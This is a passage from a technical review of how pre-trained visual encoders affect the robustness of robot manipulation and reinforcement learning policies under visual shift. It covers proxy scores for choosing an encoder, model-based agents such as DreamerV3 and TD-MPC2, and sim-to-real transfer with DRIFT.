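Pre-training can help on some tasks and hurt on others within the same benchmark. In the ResNet comparison from *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, fine-tuned ImageNet weights did worse on average than random ones, but nearly all the loss came from one of LIBERO's four task sets. Success on that set fell from 72.8% with random weights to 37.0% with ImageNet weights, while success on the long tasks rose from 66.6% to 76.8%.

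### Newer encoders

The ranking of more recent encoders also changes with the task. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation from first-person views, includes DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip. On one group of six tasks, the large DINOv3 network averaged 30% success and the large V-JEPA 2.1 network 40%. On another six, DINOv3 averaged 44% and V-JEPA 2.1 averaged 42%. An even larger V-JEPA 2.1 network reached 67% on the second group but did no better than the large one on the first. These figures measure how well the encoders support control, but not how much success each one loses when a scene changes.

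*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) does measure that loss, in a system that plans with a learned model of its environment. It trains a small extra encoder on top of the pre-trained one to give similar representations to images that require the same control, whatever the background. Under visual shift, success fell by an average of 29.4% when the whole encoder was trained from scratch. It fell by 3.0% with SimDINOv2, a relative of DINOv2, stayed the same with iBOT, and rose by 3.1% with DINOv2. The choice among these three made little difference, perhaps because the extra encoder removed most of what distinguished them. But all three learn by self-distillation, so the result is little evidence about MAE or CLIP.

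### The segmentation score

Burns and colleagues also looked for a property that would predict an encoder's robustness before anyone trained a policy on it. For vision transformers, they found that a promising predictor is how well the encoder's attention outlines objects, which its pre-training did not teach it to do.

In the last attention block, the [CLS] token gives each patch a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to the image summary. The researchers average these weights over the attention heads, enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image and convert it into a mask. They compare the mask with outlines that people have drawn around objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. If A is the area the mask covers and B is the object's true area, the score is the Jaccard index,

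J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 if they don't overlap.

Suppose a photograph has six patches, with attention weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, and a dog fills the first, second and fourth. If the mask includes every patch with more than the average weight, 0.167, it contains the first three patches. The mask and the dog share two patches and together cover four, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. An encoder that gave each of the dog's three patches a weight of 0.3 would score 1.

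Among the ten vision transformers, the score correlated strongly with success under shift. The encoders with the highest scores also kept the highest success as the researchers added objects to the scene, although extra objects might be expected to draw attention in an encoder that attends to objects.

Three other measures did less well:

- **ImageNet accuracy**, measured with a linear classifier on the frozen features, was a poor predictor for vision transformers.
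- **Shape bias** measures whether an encoder follows shape or texture when they conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. It had little relation to robustness among vision transformers but a strong one among ResNets.
- **Success in the training scenes** went with success under shift, but with large exceptions such as the smaller MVP.

These comparisons rest on very few encoders. Five of the 15 had no ready-made classifier, so the strong result for shape bias among ResNets comes from three networks. All three masked autoencoders also lacked classifiers, so ImageNet accuracy and shape bias were tested on only seven vision transformers, while the segmentation score was tested on all ten. If masked autoencoders segment objects poorly and have poor robustness, as MVP does, including them strengthens the segmentation score's correlation and gives it an advantage over the other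 two measures.

Even with ten encoders, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.95. Several of the ten also share a training recipe, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated encoders would.

The study's robot experiment adds only weak evidence. A two-armed robot learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a screwdriver, and the researchers tested it with a new light direction and new screwdriver positions. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with MoCo, which has a high segmentation score, and in none of 10 with MVP. If the two encoders were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The study also gives no success rate under the training conditions, so the policy using MVP may have learned the task badly.

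It is also unclear whether the encoders in this test were frozen, because Burns and colleagues don't say that they froze them. They describe MoCo and MVP as starting weights and otherwise follow the robot system's training procedure, which normally updates the encoder too.

Later studies give the score mixed support. Wen and colleagues found that a similar score, taken from the single best attention head, had a correlation of 0.72 with success in ordinary manipulation. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested segmentation as a predictor of success, using nine encoders, mostly frozen, and policies trained by behavior cloning. The correlation was 0.53 in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark whose test scenes differ considerably from the training scenes. It was −0.27 in Meta-World, and −0.48 and 0.05 in two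 sets of tasks modeled on real robots.

These negative results don't directly refute Burns and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues trained a small network to outline objects from the encoder's features instead of using the encoder's attention map. Those features can contain the information needed for good outlines even if the encoder doesn't attend to objects. Segmentation worked best on RoboCasa, which was also the benchmark with the clearest shift.

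Object-centered attention may accompany robustness without causing it. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) reports that image classifiers trained to copy a pre-trained network's attention maps were less robust than fine-tuned networks. Forcing their attention structure partway toward that of the fine-tuned networks didn't detectably change their robustness, so the weakness probably lay in their features. Good outlines may therefore be a sign of good features, in which case training an encoder to produce better outlines wouldn't necessarily make a policy more robust.

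### A proxy task for reinforcement learning

All the correlations for the segmentation score come from behavior cloning. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) had already tested another kind of predictor with reinforcement learning. The robot is a three-jointed finger that has to reach a cube in a bowl or push it to a goal.

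They trained 240 encoders on simulated images of this robot. Each was the encoder half of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image x into a few numbers z, here ten, and then reconstructs the image from them. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over possible codes. The second term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets its strength.

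The researchers froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on them with SAC. The policies also received the finger's joint angles and speeds and, for pushing, the goal position. The encoders were trained on cubes in eight colors and the policies on only four of these, so the researchers could test colors that were new only to the policy separately from colors that were new to both the policy and the encoder.

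Policies that earned more reward in training also tended to earn more in the test when the encoder had been trained on the test colors, but not when those colors were new to it. The encoder's reconstruction error likewise predicted reward only for colors it had been trained on. Neither measure would therefore help someone choose a pre-trained encoder that is robust to new colors.

A simple proxy task worked better. The researchers trained small networks to read seven facts from the frozen features: the three joint angles and the cube's two coordinates, rotation and color. They then measured the errors on images with different cube colors. If eₖ is the average error for fact k, scaled to make the facts comparable, the generalization score is

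G = −(1/6) Σₖ eₖ,

where the sum leaves out color, the one fact that changed. A score closer to zero is better.

Two hypothetical encoders show how this differs from an ordinary accuracy test. Encoder A has an average error of 0.05 with the training colors and 0.06 with new ones, while encoder B has 0.03 and 0.20. Encoder B is more accurate with the training colors, but its score of −0.20 predicts that a policy using it will lose track of the cube when the color changes.

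The generalization score correlated significantly with the policies' reward under the same kind of shift, and the correlation was stronger for colors new to the encoder. Most of the correlation came from errors in the cube's position and rotation, which the policies couldn't get from their other inputs. Learning to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as the proxy task, and learning to push it took about ten times as much as learning to reach it. Scores from labeled real images also correlated with success when the policies trained in simulation controlled the real finger.

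Two changes also improved robustness in the study. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped with colors the encoder had never seen. Penalizing large weights in the policy's first layer helped with both kinds of new color and only slightly reduced training reward. In terms of the return bound, the penalty probably made the head less sensitive to movement in the features. But encoders that stored each fact in a separate number were no more robust than others from which a small network could read the facts equally well.

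This is unusually direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but it comes from a narrow range of encoders. All 240 were autoencoders of one general type, trained on images of the robot that would use them. Träuble and colleagues expect other methods to show similar trends, but they didn't test whether the score can be used to choose between, say, DINOv2 and MAE.

### Measurements before policy training

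Dong and colleagues provide evidence for a related proxy, using general-purpose encoders. They train single linear layers to predict a simulator's full state from each encoder's features. The layers predict an object's position, orientation, size and material from the features inside its bounding box, and the lighting, the robot's joint angles and the gripper's pose from the features averaged over the whole image. They rescale each result so that the worst encoder gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average over all parts of the state. An encoder's score therefore depends on which others it is compared with.

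Across four sets of tasks, this score had an average correlation of 0.75 with success, compared with −0.02 for ImageNet accuracy, −0.07 for shape bias and −0.04 for segmentation. It took about 4 minutes to compute for a ResNet in Meta-World, where training and testing a policy took about 30 hours.

The score measures how well the state can be predicted from an encoder's features, but it doesn't test whether those predictions hold up when the appearance changes. An encoder even scores higher if its features predict the lighting, although one that ignored lighting would be more robust to lighting changes. Leaving lighting out of the score barely changed the correlation in the two environments where the researchers tried it. However, the score overrated MAE in one set of tasks, because MAE was best at predicting parts of the state that had little to do with success.

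In their 2026 work on sensorimotor alignment, Xie and colleagues instead scored encoders by whether scenes that call for similar arm movements have similar features. They computed this score for the 14 frozen encoders of Hu and colleagues without training any policies. The score correlated strongly with success for two learning methods, one of them behavior cloning, but the correlation for behavior cloning dropped to 0.24 with the largest number of demonstrations. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the correlation was between −0.19 and 0, perhaps because those results were too noisy for any score to predict.

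| Measure | Data needed | Tested on | Evidence under visual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation score (Burns and colleagues) | Photographs with outlined objects | 10 vision transformers, behavior cloning | Strong correlation |
| Attention on robot and objects (Tsagkas and colleagues) | Demonstrations with outlined objects | 7 vision transformers, with and without AFA, behavior cloning | Correlation of 0.81 |
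| Generalization score (Träuble and colleagues) | Labeled images from the changed scene | 240 autoencoders, SAC | Significant correlation |
| State prediction (Dong and colleagues) | Simulator states | 9 varied encoders, behavior cloning | Correlation of 0.76 in RoboCasa; the other tasks were not designed as shift tests |
| Sensorimotor alignment (Xie and colleagues) | Robot demonstrations | 14 varied encoders, three learning methods | None |

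The segmentation score is the easiest to try because it needs no data from the robot, but it applies only to vision transformers with a usable attention map. For a reinforcement learning project, the generalization score has the most relevant evidence. A team could adapt it by recording images with known object positions, training a small network to predict those positions from each candidate's frozen features, and measuring its errors after changing the lights or the tablecloth. The network should receive the features in the same form as the policy, since a summary vector and a full set of patches from one encoder can behave very differently. Träuble and colleagues did not test the score as a way to choose among general-purpose encoders. The score also can't predict whether the policy will use the object's position or some easier cue, so a team would still need to train policies on the best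 two or three candidates, with several random seeds for each, and test them in the changed scene.

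## Whether the benefit holds in model-based reinforcement learning

Nearly all the evidence so far on choosing an encoder comes from behavior cloning and model-free reinforcement learning, where the features only have to support choosing and judging actions. A model-based agent also uses its features to predict what will happen next, so an encoder that works well for behavior cloning may not suit it. The first large study, from 2024, found that frozen encoders did not help model-based agents under visual shift, but a 2025 study found that they helped a great deal when the shift was severe.

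### How DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use an encoder

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. A recurrent network updates the agent's memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), from the previous memory, code and action.
2. The encoder processes the new image oₜ. A further layer combines the result with hₜ into a distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), and the agent draws a compact code zₜ from it.
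3. A dynamics network guesses the same code from the memory alone, using p(ẑₜ | hₜ).
4. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to predict the reward, to predict whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the image.

Training reduces the errors in steps 3 and 4. Once the dynamics network can predict codes without images, the agent can simulate whole sequences of events, and its actor and critic learn from these. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) notes that the actor and critic losses do not update the world model. The encoder is therefore trained to help predict images, rewards and future codes, and only indirectly to help choose actions.

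TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) introduced in *TD-MPC2*, doesn't reconstruct images. Its encoder f turns an image into features z, and a dynamics network d predicts the next features from z and an action. Two more networks predict the reward and the later return. Starting from one real image, the model predicts several steps ahead and minimizes

Σₜ λᵗ [ ‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖² + reward errorₜ + return errorₜ ],

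where λ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight. The reward and return errors keep the encoder from giving every image the same features.

To act, TD-MPC2 samples many action sequences, predicts the states each would lead to, and scores each one by its predicted rewards plus the predicted return after its last step. It then samples new sequences near the best ones, repeats this a few times, and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence. In the ProcTHOR experiments, Srivastava and colleagues used 512 three-step sequences and six rounds of sampling.

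In either agent, a frozen encoder sits between the camera and the first trainable layer. Prediction errors still train that layer and everything after it, but not the encoder. If the pre-trained features only weakly encode something that determines the reward, such as the angle of a thin pole, training can't make them encode it more clearly.

### Held-out colors and sizes

In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested 13 types of frozen encoder with DreamerV3. The encoders included DINOv2, CLIP, R3M, VIP, VC-1 and several of the mid-level encoders that had helped PPO agents in unfamiliar buildings. They also tested TD-MPC2, but with fewer encoders and only on the DeepMind Control tasks. In all, they trained 772 DreamerV3 agents, with six random seeds for most combinations of task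 and encoder.

| Domain | Tasks | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 5 | Background colors, sizes of body parts |
| ManiSkill2, a simulated robot arm | 4 | Colors, sizes and shapes, or the objects and their positions |
| Miniworld, simple 3D rooms | 1 | Colors of the objects to pick up |

The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the possible variations and tested them on the other 20%. For example, an agent might see many background colors in training and then new ones in testing.

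The agent that learned its encoder from pixels did better under shift than every agent with a frozen encoder, when averaged over the tasks in each domain. It also learned at least as fast in most cases. VC-1 was the only frozen encoder that did well across the domains.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on images from the tasks themselves, froze them and gave them to the agents. These encoders still did worse than encoders trained along with the agent, which is evidence against blaming the pre-trained encoders' poor results on the difference between photographs and simulator images.

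The study is good evidence that training from pixels is the better choice on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the frozen-encoder agents were often worse in the training conditions too, and the comparison ranks agents by their scores under shift without measuring how far each score dropped. The shift also affected more than appearance, since changing the length of a walker's leg by up to 30% changes how the walker moves.

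Among the frozen encoders, those with varied pre-training data and those with a transformer architecture did best under shift, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that these two properties matter most. Their effects are hard to separate, because all four vision transformers were among the five encoders with varied data. The fifth, a ResNet version of CLIP, did about as well as the transformer versions, which suggests that the data matter more. Training on language made no clear difference, while training on video helped somewhat with the robot arm and in Miniworld.

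The researchers also tested features from different depths of VC-1. Those from two-thirds of the way through the network worked about as well as the final ones, but those from one-third of the way through did much worse. PIE-G had worked best with fairly early layers, so the choice of early layers evidently doesn't carry over from a ResNet with a model-free learner to a transformer with a model-based one.

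### Reward prediction as an explanation

To find out why the frozen encoders did worse, Schneider and colleagues trained agents on another task, swinging a pendulum upright. They measured how well each world model predicted 200 recorded trajectories. Across encoders, the error in predicted rewards had a correlation of −0.66 with performance under shift. The correlation for the error in predicted features was only −0.22 and not statistically significant.

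Their explanation is that frozen encoders often omit or scatter the information that determines reward. Two-dimensional projections of the agents' internal states fit this explanation, since states with similar rewards lay close together when the encoder had learned from pixels and were more mixed with other states when it was frozen.

The explanation is plausible, especially for TD-MPC2, which chooses actions by comparing predicted scores. Suppose turning left is really worth 5 and turning right 4. An error that adds 2 to both scores is harmless, but one that adds 2 only to the right turn makes the agent choose the worse action. A small average error therefore doesn't guarantee good performance. One mid-level encoder, trained to segment images, allowed accurate reward predictions but still led to poor performance.

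The two correlations are less different than they look. The reported significance levels imply about 17 data points. With so few, the first correlation is compatible with true values between about −0.26 and −0.87, and the second with values between −0.63 and +0.29. The prediction errors also come from the pendulum, while the performance scores come from the ten other tasks.

Reward errors are all on the same scale because the reward does not depend on the encoder. But the researchers measured errors in predicted features within each agent's own feature space, and an agent that discards most of the image has less to predict. A low correlation for feature errors may therefore partly reflect a poor measure of those errors.

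### New textures and weather

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) questioned whether the test had been hard enough. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they distinguish shifts that give new values to something that varied in training from "hard" shifts, which change something that had stayed constant.

They replaced DreamerV3's convolutional encoder with a small DINOv2 network or with CLIP. They froze each one, fine-tuned only the last quarter of its layers, or fine-tuned all of them. Fine-tuning used a tenth of the learning rate of the rest of the agent. Including the original encoder trained from pixels, there were seven kinds of agent, each with three random seeds.

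In the first task, a simulated arm with a camera on its wrist had to pick up an object and bring it to a green sphere. The easy test used unfamiliar objects and placed them slightly farther out than in training. The hard test also replaced the light wooden table with a darker one. The second task was driving in CARLA. The agents trained in bright, mostly clear weather, and the researchers tested them first in cloud, fog and rain and then at night in worse weather.

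The easy test reproduced the earlier negative result, with the pixel-trained agent ahead of all the agents with pre-trained encoders. But scores fell by an average of only 4.7% from training conditions, so the ranking in this test mostly repeats the ranking in training. The hard tests gave a very different result:

| Test | Loss of return, trained from pixels | Smallest loss with a pre-trained encoder |
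|---|---|---|
| New table texture | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, partially fine-tuned) |
| Driving, cloud, fog and rain | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Driving, night and bad weather | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

A loss can exceed 100% because of how the researchers normalized returns. They used

G = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (maximum return − random agent's return),

so an agent that acts at random scores 0. Suppose a random agent earns 10, the maximum is 110, and a trained agent earns 60 before a change and 7 after it. Its score falls from 0.5 to −0.03, a loss of 0.53/0.5 = 106%. The arm trained from pixels did worse than random on the new table because it tended to turn its camera away from the table.

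These differences are large, but the last column uses the best of six pre-trained variants for each test, which biases the comparison toward pre-training. The pre-trained encoders were also at least four times as large as the one trained from pixels and received sharper images, 224 pixels wide instead of 128. Training a transformer of the same size from scratch would have helped show how much these differences apart from pre-training matter.

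Pre-training didn't make learning faster. Schneider and colleagues suggest that adapting to fixed features is harder for an agent than learning its own, but fully fine-tuned encoders didn't clearly speed up learning either. Jones and colleagues suggest instead that small convolutional networks learn useful features quickly.

Their statistical test couldn't have settled the question. It compared two agents at a time by shuffling their learning curves between them. Each agent had three curves, so there were only 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three. Swapping the two groups doesn't change the test statistic, the area between their average curves, so the p-value could never fall below 2/20 = 0.1, however different the agents were.

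### Partial fine-tuning and forgetting

The arm did better on its training table the more of the encoder Jones and colleagues fine-tuned, but on the new table the fully fine-tuned arm failed as badly as one trained from pixels. In driving, the fully fine-tuned agents kept much of their return in moderately bad weather, but their return collapsed at night. Feature distortion, in which fine-tuning damages good pre-trained features, could cause this pattern.

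Partial fine-tuning was the best compromise. It gave the highest return under the hardest shift in three of the four combinations of task and encoder. The exception was DINOv2 in driving, where freezing the encoder worked best.

To measure how much the encoders had forgotten, the researchers used their features to classify ImageNet photographs, based on the categories of each photograph's five nearest neighbors in feature space. Accuracy dropped clearly after partial fine-tuning and was very poor after full fine-tuning.

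They also projected DreamerV3's codes for familiar and altered table scenes onto a plane. With the encoder trained from pixels, the two sets formed separate clusters. With the frozen encoders, the sets overlapped. They still overlapped considerably after partial fine-tuning but separated after full fine-tuning. Such projections distort distances, so they are more useful for illustrating the change than for measuring it.

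Three properties of the agents had these correlations with return under the hardest shift:

| Property | Driving | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Segmentation score of the attention maps | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Return in training conditions | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Burns and colleagues found that for frozen vision transformers, ImageNet accuracy predicted robustness poorly and the segmentation score predicted it well. Here both measures predict robustness, probably because both fall as fine-tuning erases what the encoder learned earlier. They may be of little help in choosing between two frozen encoders.

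Two encoders and three degrees of fine-tuning gave only six agents with a pre-trained encoder. With six points, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.98. Partial fine-tuning also often beat freezing even though it lowered both scores, so the scores can't explain its advantage. Jones and colleagues attribute that advantage to better adaptation to the task, including lower errors in predicted reward.

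Accurate reward prediction connects the two studies. It helps an agent perform well in conditions like those of training, and such an agent stays ahead when test conditions differ only mildly. Good training performance did not protect the arm trained from pixels, which had the best return on its training table but did worse than random on the new one.

### Making a pixel-trained world model robust

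Neither study gave its pixel-trained agents strong data augmentation, so both leave open whether a world model needs pre-training to withstand hard shifts. *VIGOR* tested an alternative. It trained agents on clean scenes and tested them under seven kinds of visual change absent from those scenes, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. The scores are average returns over ten random seeds:

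| Agent | DeepMind Control | Robosuite (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, model-free | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA, model-free, strong augmentation | 726 | 83 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |

VIGOR strongly alters half of the images in each training batch. It trains the dynamics network to predict the same future features whether an image is strongly altered or only lightly shifted. Another loss keeps the encoder's features for the two versions similar.

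Both parts matter, particularly for the robot arm. On two of the arm tasks, removing the dynamics loss cut the score to 46% of the full method's. Strongly altering every image also cut the score on two DeepMind Control tasks to 48%.

The paper argues that model-based agents are especially fragile because errors in the features grow as the model predicts further ahead. If each predicted step multiplies an error by 1.2, the error is 1.7 times as large after three steps and 15 times as large after fifteen, but a factor of 0.8 would shrink it. So the effect depends on the learned dynamics and on how far ahead the agent plans.

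The argument applies less directly to DreamerV3, which generates long imagined sequences during training, when the images are familiar. In use, its actor chooses actions from the current code and memory without planning ahead, though an error can still persist in the memory. In the table, DreamerV3 did slightly better than DrQ-v2 on the DeepMind Control tasks and clearly better with the arm, so model-based agents don't seem to be more fragile as a class.

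VIGOR's results show that a world model trained from pixels can become much more robust without outside images. The comparison didn't include an agent with a frozen encoder, so it can't show which remedy is better. VIGOR still performed poorly when the camera rotated.

### New values and new kinds of change

The two main studies would be consistent if pre-training helps when the test changes something that never varied in training, but adds little when the test only brings a new value of something that did vary. An agent that has practiced with hundreds of background colors already has a reason to ignore color, but it has no such reason to ignore the table's appearance if it has only ever seen one table.

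Jones and colleagues' robot-arm experiment supports the rule, because the same agents gave opposite results in the two tests. Srivastava and colleagues' ProcTHOR experiments also fit it, since each agent trained in one unchanging house and frozen DINOv2 features helped both TD-MPC2 and PPO under the full shift. The benefit to both is evidence against the idea that the learning algorithm determines the result.

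Some of the best support comes from model-free agents. In the Doom experiments of Sax and colleagues, frozen encoders had an advantage that disappeared when the researchers varied the wall textures in training. Only the training changed. Jones and colleagues changed the test instead, and their hard test was probably also more severe, so severity could explain their result equally well.

Experiments on planning toward a goal image complicate the rule. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a world model that predicts how the patch features of a frozen DINOv2 encoder will change. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with LeWM and PLDM, two world models that learned their encoders from pixels. The task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block into position on a flat canvas. All three models learned from recorded expert behavior, without rewards.

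| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Pusher's color | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block's color | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Canvas color | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher's size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block's size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Pusher's shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block's shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

DINO-WM kept 90% of its original success rate when the pusher or the block changed color, while the other models kept between 16% and 43% of theirs. But its original rate was so much lower that after the change it was only slightly ahead of the others, or not ahead at all. The scores for altered scenes are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 attempts per score, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

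When the pusher changed size, DINO-WM kept only 20% of its success rate, less than either of the other methods. Pre-training can therefore help with some unfamiliar changes and not others, so the rule must also require that pre-training has made the encoder stable under the particular change. A new size also alters how the pusher touches the block, which no encoder can make up for on its own.

### Rival explanations

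The studies differ in several other ways that could account for their results.

| | Schneider and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
| Scenes | Simple bodies, robot arm, plain rooms | Robot arm, driving | Furnished houses |
| Did the changed factor vary in training? | Yes | Not in the hard tests | No |
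| Features | One vector per image | DINOv2 patches or CLIP's [CLS] token | Average of the patches |
| First trainable layers | One linear layer | One layer | Several layers |
| DreamerV3 reconstructs | Frozen features | Pixels | n/a |

Pre-trained encoders might help only in realistic scenes, because their training images include many streets and furnished rooms but few stick figures on plain floors. But realism can't explain why the same robot arm at the same table gave opposite results in the easy and hard tests. PIE-G's success with simulated walkers also counts against this explanation, although PIE-G was model-free.

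Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a single linear layer may have prevented the agents in the 2024 study from extracting the information they needed. Schneider and colleagues had tested this by replacing the linear layer with several nonlinear ones, which made almost no difference. They ran this test only for DreamerV3 with VC-1 or an encoder trained from pixels, on a handful of tasks, so the explanation is unlikely but not ruled out.

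How the first layer is trained may matter more than its form. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* that frozen features carry information about textures and lighting that wastes a world model's capacity. Their method also uses a linear layer, but trains part of its output to match the robot's own position readings. It improved planning in several simulated tasks. The experiments they describe concern prediction and control, so the method's effect on robustness to new textures or lighting remains an open question.

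Receiving only one vector per image may have held back the agents in the 2024 study. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, frozen CLIP, which supplied 768 numbers per image from its [CLS] token, did much worse than frozen DINOv2, which supplied 98,304 from its patches. The encoders also differ in their pre-training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the patches. Robustness doesn't seem to require a full grid of patches, since partially fine-tuned CLIP withstood the hard shifts and averaging the patches was enough for a large benefit in ProcTHOR.

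Schneider and colleagues' DreamerV3 agents had to reconstruct the frozen features, including any irrelevant information in them. This might have wasted capacity, but TD-MPC2, which doesn't reconstruct anything, also did worse with frozen encoders on their tasks.

One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would train agents on the robot-arm task with one, five or fifty table textures and test them all on the same new textures, so that the test's severity and realism stay constant. Each group would include agents trained from pixels, with and without strong augmentation, and agents with frozen and partially fine-tuned DINOv2 encoders. If the rule is right, the advantage of the pre-trained encoders should be large with one training texture and shrink as the number of textures grows.

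An experiment could test the other explanations by repeating the frozen condition with a [CLS] token, averaged patches and all the patches, each followed by either one linear layer or several nonlinear ones. Adding a model-free agent with the same features would show directly whether the learning algorithm matters. The experiment would need many more than three random seeds per condition, because returns vary widely between DreamerV3 runs.

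## Transfer from simulation to real robots

In most of the experiments so far, policies were both trained and tested in a simulator. Sim-to-real transfer, which means running a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot, is a harder test because it changes almost the whole image at once. Rendered surfaces are cleaner than real ones and their shadows are simpler, while a real camera adds noise and blur. The physics also changes, since real motors lag behind their commands and friction never quite matches the simulated value.

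An encoder trained on photographs could help with the change in appearance from simulation to reality. Camera images resemble its pre-training data more than renders do, so it may give a rendered peg and a real peg similar features. Training it further in simulation could make these features less similar, because that training would use only renders.

A visual encoder cannot correct differences between simulated and real physics. For example, a simulated arm may complete every commanded movement while the real arm stops 3 millimeters short. Even if the encoder represents the peg's position perfectly, the policy will miss a hole with 2 millimeters of clearance unless it has learned to use new observations to correct the arm's position.

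### Calibration and domain randomization

Engineers usually reduce the physical mismatch by system identification, adjusting the simulator until the simulated robot moves like the real one. *VIRAL* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that learned in simulation to carry objects between two tables. Its developers recorded the real fingers closing and opening, replayed the same commands in simulation, and tuned the stiffness, damping and inertia of the simulated fingers to match. They doubt that this approach can cover daily life, because each garment, cardboard box or oil stain would need its own tuning.

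Domain randomization is the standard tool for handling differences in appearance between simulation and the real world. The simulator randomly chooses new textures, lights and camera positions for each training episode, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. This is a form of data augmentation, but unlike edits to finished images, it can change the texture of a single object and still render its shadows correctly. Engineers often randomize friction and object sizes too.

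In *VIRAL*, removing all visual randomization cut success by 35%, but that test ran in simulation with every randomization switched on, so it favored policies trained on the same variations. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models on real robots. In one set of trials, a policy trained on clean simulated scenes succeeded in 6 of 240 attempts when the real background, lighting, clutter or objects changed. Randomizing backgrounds in training raised this to only 24 of 240, though the gain extended to changes in lighting and clutter.

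Randomization in simulation can be enough for transfer without pre-training. In *Squint*, Almuzairee and Christensen (2026) trained a two-layer convolutional encoder with a variant of SAC, using images of only 16 × 16 pixels. They built a close copy of their laboratory setup in simulation and randomized its lighting, colors, camera and physics. After 15 minutes of training per task, the policies succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts at reaching for, lifting, placing and stacking objects with a small real arm. Without color jitter in training, they succeeded in 58 of 80. Almuzairee and Christensen also noticed that slight changes in the laboratory's lighting reduced the deployed agent's performance.

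### How DRIFT works

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, combined reinforcement learning, randomization and a frozen encoder in a method called DRIFT. A small frozen DINOv3 network turns each image from a camera on the robot's wrist into patch features, which a trainable attention module condenses into a few vectors. A small transformer combines these vectors with the robot's joint readings and outputs how far to move each joint. The researchers found that DINOv3's [CLS] token alone was not enough for precise manipulation.

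PPO trains the attention module and the transformer. It also trains a critic, which receives the simulator's exact state s, including the positions and speeds of objects, while the policy receives only the image and joint readings o. In its simplest form, the critic's verdict on an action is the advantage

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the critic's estimate of future return and s′ is the next state. If the critic expects 5 before an action and 6 after it, with no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.94, and PPO makes the action more likely. To keep each update small, it maximizes the average of

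min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)A), where ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o).

Once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, increasing its probability further brings no gain. The critic's access to the exact state reduces errors in the advantage A and causes no problem on the real robot, which uses only the policy.

Freezing the encoder mainly saves computation, because PPO does not backpropagate through it and can reuse each image's features for up to four passes over the data. The agent therefore collects far more experience per hour.

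The training scenes varied in table texture, object appearance, friction, lighting and camera position. The researchers also replaced the backgrounds with about 27,000 natural images. They calibrated the camera and fitted the simulated motors to recordings of the real arm, a Franka Research 3.

### DRIFT against two-phase distillation

The usual alternative is to train a teacher policy by reinforcement learning on the simulator's exact state, then train a student to copy it from images. In Marangola and colleagues' version, the student acts and the teacher labels each situation the student reaches with the action the teacher would have taken. Unlike an ordinary cloned policy, the student therefore practices recovering from its own mistakes. But the teacher may act on something the student can't see, such as a hole outside the camera's view.

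The tasks were to lift a cube (Pick-Cube), push a T-shaped block onto a marked position (Push-T), and insert a square peg into a hole with 2 millimeters of clearance (Peg-Insertion). Both methods used the same policy architecture and computing budget. None of the policies trained on real data.

| Task | Method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-Insertion | DRIFT | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
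| Peg-Insertion | Distillation, frozen encoder | 78.5% | 23.3% | 30 |
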